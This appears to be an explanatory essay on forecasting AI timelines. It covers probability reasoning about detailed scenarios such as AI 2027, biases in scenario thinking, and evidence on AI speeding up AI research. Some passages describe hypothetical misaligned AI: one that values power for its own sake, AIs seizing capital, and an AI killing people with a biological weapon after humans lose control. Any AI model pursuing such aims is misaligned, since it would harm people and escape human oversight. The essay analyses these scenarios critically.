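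Besiroglu counts capabilities instead. Over about ten years, he said, AI gained a major new one roughly every three years: first complex games, then language, then reasoning. Developers increased training compute about a billionfold or more over the same period, and he thinks they can increase it only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold before the cost takes up a sizable share of world output. The remaining capabilities, which might include agency and staying coherent over long tasks, should therefore take longer.

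But nobody can observe how many capabilities are left, so Besiroglu had to reason his way to an answer, as scenario writers do. He and Erdil trust such reasoning enough to give a date for AGI but not enough to describe the years before it. That is defensible, since a date with a wide margin of error commits them to less than a full scenario would, but their forecast differs from a scenario only in degree.

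They also named evidence that would change their minds. Besiroglu would expect AGI much sooner if an AI could download and finish a newly released video game that had no online guides, or if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion. Some people on LessWrong are more cautious and refuse to give even a median date for AGI. They argue that forecasters' successes on other subjects show only that people can forecast some things with limited precision, and that nobody knows how far this ability extends to something unprecedented.

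### Is slow change a forecast too?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also offer no dated scenario, but they are concerned less with how unknowable the future is than with what will determine how fast AI changes society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a research nonprofit called STABL and sorted responses to AI along two axes. One is how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The other is how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organizational inertia.

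Kapoor and colleagues criticize two one-sided views. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's harshest critics, assume that superintelligence would remove every bottleneck. Others treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. In medicine, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the second answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but ask how to make drug testing faster.

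They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and people and organizations to change more slowly. That is a long-range forecast, even without a date. Narayanan and Kapoor were more explicit in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expected AI's spread through many fields to lag decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. That forecast will have been wrong if hospitals, courts and government departments reorganize themselves around AI by 2032.

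Their forecast commits them to much less than *AI 2027* does. It doesn't depend on which company leads or who wins an election, and the slow electrification of American factories gives it some historical support. But it is harder to test. If regulators cut the usual length of drug trials from eight years to four by 2035, Kapoor and colleagues could call this slow, because AI had found the drugs in weeks, while their opponents could call it a revolution. A testable version might be that most new drugs approved in the United States in 2035 will have spent at least five years in human trials. Also, if STABL's own work succeeds in removing bottlenecks, change will come faster than its founders' forecast implies.

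Their evidence so far is mostly about capabilities. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result is a reason to doubt that AI could already run a research program by itself, but it provides little information about how quickly a hospital will change in 2035. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

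### Acting on an unstated future

Scenario writers have a good reply to everyone who declines to write a scenario. These people still make decisions that depend on how they expect AI to develop, and nobody can check expectations they don't share.

Mechanize is a clear example, because its founders want to automate labor as fast as possible. Erdil estimates that each year of delay could mean the deaths of 100 to 200 million people who are alive today and might otherwise have benefited. He and Besiroglu don't think slowing down would clearly make a catastrophe less likely, partly because they believe alignment research makes little progress without larger models. They also think nobody has much influence over the distant future. Besiroglu acknowledged that people could have much more influence if a few laboratories' decisions shaped the transition, but he expects it to happen through many companies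 responding to economic pressure.

The case for speed therefore relies on a gradual takeoff spread across the economy. If events looked more like *AI 2027*, going faster could use up the few spare months that scenario's better ending depends on.

Erdil and Besiroglu have described parts of the future they expect. AIs start as a small part of the workforce and eventually do nearly all the work, within laws and norms that people made. Wages probably rise at first and fall later, when people already own enormous amounts of capital. Patel asked why such powerful AIs wouldn't simply take that capital. Erdil answered that they would gain little, since they would already receive almost all the income, and would lose something by breaking the rules they relied on. Patel brought up the East India Company, which could have kept trading with the Mughals but took over instead.

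A scenario would require more than competing analogies. Its author would have to say who commands the army when AIs do most of the work, and what an AI-run company does when a parliament raises its taxes. Erdil and Besiroglu may have good answers, but they would have to write them down before critics could examine them.

This reply is weaker against people whose choices make sense in most futures. A family can buy fire insurance without predicting how its house might burn down. The better institutions that Erdil wants, and the faster drug testing that Kapoor and colleagues want, would be useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or never. But accelerating AI as much as possible could be a terrible mistake in a future that serious forecasters consider likely, and so could halting it. Anyone who proposes either should be able to describe at least one believable way for it to turn out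 well.

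## How likely is a detailed story to come true?

A believable story can still be very unlikely, because each added event is one more thing that has to happen. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all (the conjunction rule). For example, a banking crisis and a recession in 2031 can't be more likely than a recession in 2031. This is true even if every banking crisis causes a recession, because recessions also happen without one.

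A long story can be very unlikely to come true even if each of its steps is likely. Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. With twenty such steps, it is about 1 percent.

### When one step makes the next more likely

The steps of a real scenario affect one another and often share a cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to prove easy or hard to automate. Each of the ten steps has a 95 percent chance if it is easy and a 65 percent chance if it is hard, so every step still averages 80 percent. The whole story then has a 60 percent chance if research is easy to automate (0.95¹⁰) and a 1 percent chance if it is hard (0.65¹⁰). The average is 31 percent, almost three times the figure for ten unconnected steps.

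The difference arises because early steps reveal which world this is. Before anything has happened, the tenth step has an 80 percent chance. Once the first nine have happened, the hard world is very unlikely, and the tenth step has a 94 percent chance. So the correct way to multiply is to give each step the probability it would have if all the earlier ones had already happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

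In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75 percent. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the case, acknowledges that the low starting figure may have been reasonable. The error was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at the next.

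In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate a more general mistake. People list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply, and get a tiny number. The number comes out too low partly because they fail to update on the earlier stages, and partly because they avoid extreme probabilities. Saying 80 percent when the right answer is 95 percent is a modest error for one stage, but repeated over twenty stages it turns a 36 percent chance into 1 percent. A skeptic can also make almost anything look impossible by listing more stages.

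Updating properly is hard even for people who know they should do it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post discussed an estimate, built from about 30 probabilities, of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. The estimate implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone develops the technology for revival. A careful forecaster would have to make adjustments like this at nearly every stage.

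Multiplying also gives the probability of only one route to an outcome, while people usually care about the outcome itself. If five independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has a 10 percent chance, the outcome has a 41 percent chance. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills people with a biological weapon. Lifland told AXRP that the team had to pick some mechanism, but considered the outcome overdetermined once everyone was deferring to misaligned AIs. Finding the weapon far-fetched is a reason to doubt that scene, but only a weak reason to doubt that people could lose control.

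Other commenters thought Yudkowsky went too far in calling this a fallacy and advising people never to reason this way. One who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters routinely multiplied the probabilities of stages. The formula above is always true, and the name "multiple-stage fallacy" makes it easy to dismiss a calculation without finding anything wrong with it. A critic should say which probability is too low or which route is missing.

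Dependence between events can also make a story less likely. In *AI 2027*, the public learns from a leaked memo that the AI may be misaligned, and in one ending the company races on anyway. The leak makes a government crackdown more likely, so the probability of both the leak and the continued race is probably lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus called the story a "house of improbable longshots" and argued against it by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it requires. These included AI agents becoming reliable, governments making very specific choices and machines developing the motives that the plot needs. He supposed that eight such conditions had a 5 percent chance each, which he considered generous, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. The whole story would then have a probability of 0.05⁸, or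 about 1 in 26 billion.

Nearly all of that improbability comes from assuming that the conditions are independent. Suppose instead that AI has a 5 percent chance of advancing about as fast as in the scenario, and that each of the eight conditions has an 80 percent chance if it does and a 1 percent chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has roughly a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance of all eight is now 0.05 × 0.8⁸, or about 1 in 120. That is still unlikely, and these figures are no better supported than Marcus's. But an estimate isn't very useful if changing one assumption can multiply it by 200 million.

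Marcus's argument is stronger when applied to the story's dates. Most events in the story need earlier ones to happen on time, so a delay to any of them pushes back everything that follows. That is a good reason to expect superintelligence later than December 2027, but not to conclude that it will never arrive. Marcus wrote that he couldn't promise AGI wouldn't arrive within ten years.

### Why detail is persuasive

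Marcus also said that *AI 2027* reminded him of the Linda problem, the best-known experiment on the conjunction rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

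Many students still made this error when Tversky and Kahneman tried to stop them from reading "bank teller" as a teller who wasn't a feminist. After they changed the shorter option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent of 75 students rated the feminist teller as more probable. When 60 students chose which statement to bet on for a hypothetical $10 prize, 56 percent picked the one that was less likely to pay. Training in statistics helped, but 36 percent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same error.

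People seem to have judged how well each statement fitted Linda instead of how likely it was. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule. Readers of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake. In the story, a company ignores warnings because China is close behind. That detail fits what many readers already believe about companies and China, so it can make the story feel more probable even though adding it makes the story less probable.

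Some researchers doubt that the Linda answer is a real mistake. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* suggests that the experimenters may know things about Linda that the participants don't. A participant might reasonably treat the wording as a clue about her.

An experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 is harder to explain away. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. For one question, some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events together. Each person saw only one version, so, as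 the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have read the short version as "suspension but no invasion".

Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate because it gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, one that many apparently hadn't thought of themselves. Scenarios can therefore help forecasters by bringing neglected causes to mind, but they can also mislead them. A forecaster who learns of a new cause should also raise their estimate for a suspension from any cause, and that estimate should stay above their estimate for the invasion and suspension together.

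Readers can't apply the threefold gap to *AI 2027* as a correction. It comes from one-sentence stories with tiny probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had designed their problems to produce errors.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a story about what would cause it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than students who imagined Ford winning did. In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a college football team having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl game, but imagining didn't affect predictions of its win-loss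 record. Carroll also asked some students in each experiment to explain the imagined event, and this made no further difference.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such experiments, attributes the effect to the way people imagine or explain something. They temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they search less for evidence of other possibilities, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards.

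Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 story in much the same way. Before writing each year, he assumed that his version of the previous one had happened. If the review is right, this method will tend to make authors more confident in their scenarios even when they learn nothing by writing them. Adding another ending may not help much. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow the same events until late 2027 and involve a very fast takeoff, so reading both does not lead a reader to imagine a slow one.

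Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because a plan usually succeeds through a series of likely steps, which are easy to narrate, but can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. A chip shortage, a lawsuit, a war over Taiwan or a loss of confidence among investors could delay superintelligence, but none is likely enough to seem an obvious choice for the plot. If there were ten independent obstacles like these, each with a 7 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 52 percent.

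### Experts who imagined too much

An obvious remedy is to make people imagine many futures instead of one, but this can make their probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes trying it on political experts, with one exercise about Japan's economy and another about whether Canada would break up, held at around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. In the Canadian exercise, as Jason Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, and these added up to 100 percent. They then gave a probability to each of a branching set of more detailed possibilities, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. This time the total averaged 158 percent.

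Since only one of those futures could happen, the total should have stayed at 100. The experts could picture each branch vividly and gave it a substantial chance, but didn't lower the chances of the others enough. So splitting the future into many alternatives and adding up their probabilities can make change look too likely, just as multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of stages can make it look too unlikely.

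The people who were normally better at forecasting were affected most. Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes' probabilities added up to 209 percent. According to Econlib (2006), foxes who specialized in the subject were the worst affected, while hedgehogs protected themselves by dismissing the odder possibilities.

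The experts then had to adjust their numbers to add up to 100 again. This would have restored the original forecasts if the exercise had inflated every possibility equally. Instead, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. One probable reason is that the exercise had inflated some possibilities more than others. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, Steve LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario raised experts' estimates of its probability more when it involved change than when things stayed as they were, and that the problem grew worse as the scenarios became more detailed.

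This suggests that scenario exercises don't produce better probabilities, but the evidence on accuracy is limited. Canada didn't break up, so anything that made a breakup seem more likely was bound to make people's forecasts worse. The same exercise about the Soviet Union in 1988 might have improved them. AI could turn out to be more like the Soviet Union than Canada, but the fact that its scenarios feel plausible doesn't show that it will.

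### Every future contains unlikely details

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Lifland a good answer to the charge that *AI 2027* is improbable. Filan said that many of its concrete details are unlikely, but that plenty of unlikely concrete things will happen however the world turns out. Lifland agreed. Neither was replying to Marcus, but the point further weakens his calculation. An accurate forecast of 2016 would have included Trump's nomination and Leicester City winning the English football league, for which some bookmakers had offered odds of 5,000 to 1. A forecaster who calculated the combined probability of that year's events in advance would have rejected the accurate forecast.

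Readers would therefore learn little from Marcus's 1 in 26 billion even if it were correct, because any equally detailed story, including one in which AI progress stalls, would also have a probability close to zero. It is more useful to ask whether *AI 2027* is more or less likely than an equally detailed alternative, or whether its main events are likely in any form. But Filan's answer doesn't address Marcus's comparison to Linda. Readers may still think the particular events they read about are more likely than they are.

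This is also why a writer can't choose the most likely event at every step, and the problem gets worse the longer the story runs. In Lifland's example, a major shock has a 3 percent chance of happening each month. If the months are independent, the chance of a decade without one is 0.97¹²⁰, or 2.6 percent. The expected number of shocks is 120 × 0.03, or 3.6, and the chance of at least two is 88 percent.

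The quiet decade is still the single most likely sequence of months. It is about 34,000 times as likely as, for example, a decade with shocks in only March 2028, June 2031 and October 2034. But there are 280,840 ways to place three shocks in 120 months, and together they have a 21 percent chance. The most likely sequence can therefore be a poor guide to what will probably happen. If shocks come in clusters, quiet decades are more common. Suppose the monthly chance of a shock is 1 percent in half of all decades and 5 percent in the rest. The expected number of shocks is still 3.6, but the chance of a quiet decade rises to 15 percent.

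The same problem can make a scenario run too fast. Suppose AI has to pass through five stages, each with a 60 percent chance of taking six months and a 40 percent chance of taking eighteen because something goes wrong. An author who picks the most likely duration for each stage makes a sensible choice every time, but gets a story that lasts two and a half years when the average is four and a half. If the delays are independent, there is only an 8 percent chance that no stage is delayed.

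A writer could fix this by drawing events at random in proportion to their probabilities. For the decade of shocks, the story would then usually include two or more, at arbitrary dates. Writing several versions with different draws would be better still. Lifland said the drawback is that critics can then call any one of the stranger events crazy, and they will probably be right that that exact event won't happen.

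### What to take from a scenario

But leaving out the details can make a forecast too vague to be useful. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, an inflation forecast of 3 to 12 percent is more likely to be right than one of 6 to 9 percent, but the narrower one may well be more useful. Scenario writers can keep the details as long as readers don't mistake them for the forecast.

What a reader can reasonably take from a scenario is a separate estimate for each of its main features. This means replacing the particular event in the story with a broader question that other routes could also answer:

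| What happens in *AI 2027* | What to estimate |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain's AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027 | When will any company's AI be able to do all of its coding? |
| Superintelligence follows by December | How long will it take to get from there to superintelligence? |
| China steals the leading model's weights | Will the leading country's advantage be more than a year or only a few months? |
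| Agent-4 values power and resources for their own sake | Will the most capable AI have important aims that its makers didn't intend? |
| The AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon | Would a misaligned AI in control kill most people, by any means? |

The estimate depends a great deal on how the question is worded. Lifland gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that the AI would have the exact goals described in the story. A reader who saw only that estimate would think the authors were much less worried about misalignment than they were.

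The experiments suggest writing down estimates before reading the story. If the estimates rise afterwards, the reader should be able to name the fact or argument responsible, and a vivid scene doesn't count as either. It also helps to think in numbers of cases instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When students were asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 percent made this mistake, and only 11 percent did when they also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* could likewise imagine 100 futures and estimate how many contain superintelligence by 2032, and how many of *those* contain a misaligned one.

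Suppose the answers are 30 and 12. The probability of *AI 2027* is far smaller than the 12 percent chance of early, misaligned superintelligence, because the 12 percent also includes all the futures in which OpenBrain has no equivalent, China steals nothing and nobody leaks a memo.

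## Why are 2035 and 2045 so much harder than 2030?

Forecasting errors compound. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs will grow between twofold and fourfold a year. The high estimate then doubles relative to the low one every year:

| Date | Years from December 2026 | Low estimate | High estimate | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
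| End of 2030 | 4 | 16 times today's level | 256 times | 16 |
| End of 2035 | 9 | 512 times | about 262,000 times | 512 |
| End of 2045 | 19 | about 524,000 times | about 275 billion times | about 524,000 |

The last column assumes that the forecaster is wrong in the same direction every year, as people tend to be when they misunderstand what drives the growth. If growth is faster than forecast in some years and slower in others, the errors partly cancel and the range widens more slowly.

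The same uncertainty about growth also affects dates. If AGI needs 256 times today's computing power, it arrives at the end of 2030 with fast growth and at the end of 2034 with slow growth. If it needs 262,000 times today's computing power, it arrives at the end of 2035 with fast growth and at the end of 2044 with slow growth. The same difference in growth therefore shifts the date by four years for the nearer target and nine for the more distant one.

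### Where current estimates put AGI

Recent estimates of when AGI will arrive range from before 2035 to after 2045. The earliest are from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which the AI Futures Project published on November 10, 2026. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

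Scott Alexander's estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* are more spread out. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s as of early 2026.

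| Forecaster | Date of estimate | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Scott Alexander | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Prediction markets and compute-based models | Early 2026 | Various definitions of AGI | Central estimates in the 2030s |
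| Ege Erdil | 2025 | AI able to do everything a remote worker does | Around 2045 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |

These estimates are hard to compare. The researchers answered their survey three years ago, and Sarma and colleagues note that its median was 13 years earlier than the median of a survey conducted one year before. Rewording the same question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project's estimate is the newest, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Alexander says he mostly defers to the group's timelines and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Lifland has now moved his date to 2027, so Alexander's numbers may be out of date too.

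Lifland's estimates changed a lot in 2026. Until April, his median for AI that could take over a company's coding was early 2032. AI Futures Project then moved it to mid-2030, partly because he had cut his estimate of how long AI's task time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4.5. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

### A year that could be two different worlds

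On Alexander's numbers, there is about a 52 percent chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2035. The world would be very different with AGI than without it, so an average of the two outcomes describes neither. Suppose AI will do 60 percent of office work in 2035 if AGI has arrived, and 10 percent if it hasn't. With even odds, the average is 35 percent. A government that planned for 35 percent would have far too little money for laid-off workers if AGI had arrived, and far too much if it hadn't.

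Even a forecaster's most likely scenario can be a poor guide to 2035. In the scenario that Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and takes until the late 2030s to automate more than half of jobs. In 2035, then, AGI has existed for about four years and people still do much of the work. But his probabilities imply a 48 percent chance that AGI won't exist at the end of 2035, and a 25 percent chance that it will have existed for at least eight years by then.

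The age of AGI matters because further advances could follow it quickly. Alexander also estimates the wait between AGI and an AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year, if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He gives a 25 percent chance that the wait is less than 2 years, 50 percent that it is less than 10, and 75 percent that it is less than 50. Interpolating between his figures, and assuming that the wait doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, gives roughly these chances:

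| State of the world | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 64% | 48% | 25% |
| AGI, but not yet a century of technology in a year | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| AI able to produce a century of technology in a year | 9% | 19% | 35% |

A forecaster who describes 2030 as a world without AGI will probably be right. For 2035, none of the three scenarios has a better than even chance. By 2045 even the least likely has a 25 percent chance, and the scenarios differ more from one another than they did in 2030, because the most advanced AI may have been at work for more than a decade.

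The difficulty depends more on when AGI is likely to arrive than on the calendar year. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is close to even, and 2030 is nearly as hard to describe as 2035. Waiting for more evidence won't necessarily help. AI Futures Project pointed out in a reply to a reader that if AGI starts to look further away, forecasters may become less certain of its date, because their probability spreads over more years.

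### When AI speeds up AI research

Feedback makes forecasting even harder, because each year brings more change once AI speeds up AI research. At twice the old pace, the nine years to the end of 2035 would bring 18 years' worth of progress, almost as much as the 19 years to the end of 2045 would bring at the old pace.

Suppose AGI is ten years away at the old pace, but each year's worth of progress makes research 10 percent faster. The first year's worth takes a year, the second takes 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91 years, the third takes 0.83, and so on. All ten take 6.8 years. The table shows how the total changes with the strength of the feedback, and what happens if the target is 30 years' worth of progress away instead:

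| Speed gained with each year's worth of progress | Time to cover 10 years' worth | Time to cover 30 years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 30 years |
| 5% | 8.1 years | 16.1 years |
| 10% | 6.8 years | 10.4 years |
| 20% | 5.0 years | 6.0 years |

For the more distant target, a forecaster who thinks the gain is 5 percent when it is really 10 percent will predict a date almost six years too late. One who ignores feedback will predict a date almost twenty years too late.

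Nobody knows which row is right. AI adds to the supply of research labor, but good ideas become harder to find, and researchers need chips to test them. The pace could keep rising or fall back, depending on which effect is stronger. Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking and doubts that anyone else has worked it out. He writes that the feedback "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical". *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

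Past trends are a limited guide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI's abilities, including straight lines and curves that bend sharply upwards, and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but reasoning models seem to have caused it. A new kind of model might raise the pace only once, whereas feedback could keep raising it. The two can look the same on a graph for a year or two but lead to very different outcomes by 2035.

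### The curve that reached infinity

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* shows how much a forecast can depend on the shape of a curve. It extended the trend in AI's task time horizon until AI could do the work of a superhuman coder. In one version, the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. In another, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the last. The model then adjusted separately for AI speeding up research.

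titotal, the physicist who found mistakes in the model, objected most strongly to the second version. Doublings that keep shrinking by 10 percent add up to a finite time, 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, by which point the time horizon is infinite. Beyond that, the formula stops making sense. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number.

This doesn't by itself make the curve a bad choice. As titotal acknowledged, the authors could say that it only has to hold until AI becomes a superhuman coder, when their model switches to another method. But a curve heading for infinity also makes the starting point almost irrelevant. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years. The model started at 15 minutes, and a Reddit user tried starting it at 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year and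 leaving out the adjustment for faster research, the two starting points give these waits:

| Starting time horizon | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

The weaker AI can't do anything useful at the start, yet it needs only eight extra months if each doubling is quicker than the last, compared with more than thirteen extra years if doubling is steady. When the Reddit user ran the full simulation, which mixed both curves and varied other settings, the median date for a superhuman coder was 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

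The rate at which the doubling times shrink matters much more. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, an AI starting at 15 minutes would need 51 months to reach the ten-year threshold, compared with 28 months if each took 15 percent less. The original model used exactly 10 percent in every run, so its range of dates left out one of the biggest uncertainties.

titotal also found the case for ever-quicker doubling weak. The authors argued that people don't need many extra skills to go from week-long tasks to year-long ones. titotal answered that AI learns from examples, and that there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. The authors also pointed to faster growth in 2024 and 2025, but that could have been a one-time gain from training AI to act as an agent. And they noted that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. This actually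 suggests slower progress, because the older models had existed for longer before their release, so more time had passed between generations than the release dates imply.

Lifland agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and his revised model allowed the rate of shrinkage to vary. The authors kept ever-quicker doubling as a possibility, partly because a superhuman AI should eventually be able to handle tasks of any length. That is a fair argument that the curve will bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show whether it will do so in 2026 or 2040.

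AI Futures Project later moved closer to titotal's position. In August 2026, it wrote that its time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that people disagree about the curve's shape, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". Lifland also wrote that he was glad he hadn't fully trusted the *AI 2027* model. The model's median forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028. His own was 2030, which by August 2026 he thought looked closer to the truth.

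The group's new preferred method uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift in August was 2, and thought AI could take over all of a company's coding once the uplift reached about 20. He assumed that the uplift minus 1 would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of mid-2028. The date depends on the starting uplift, as it should. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

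Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the settings for all three methods, so the agreement between the methods was weaker evidence than it seemed. Less than three months later, the whole group moved its forecasts to earlier dates.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, a small METR team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

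The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

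METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of it. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the estimate by Lifland and colleagues that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

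A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labor, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI improves through better software and more computing power. If software alone is responsible for the doubling, it must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
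2. Better software requires both research labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labor, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also gives a reason to doubt this, because if ten times as much labor only doubles the pace, the acceleration can compound only if each advance adds enough new labor to overcome steep diminishing returns.

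The assessment is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence about how strong the feedback will be. METR estimated how fast progress is now, while dates like those in the feedback table depend on how much each further advance increases that speed. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

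Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. The published evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show how quickly AI is improving at open-ended research.

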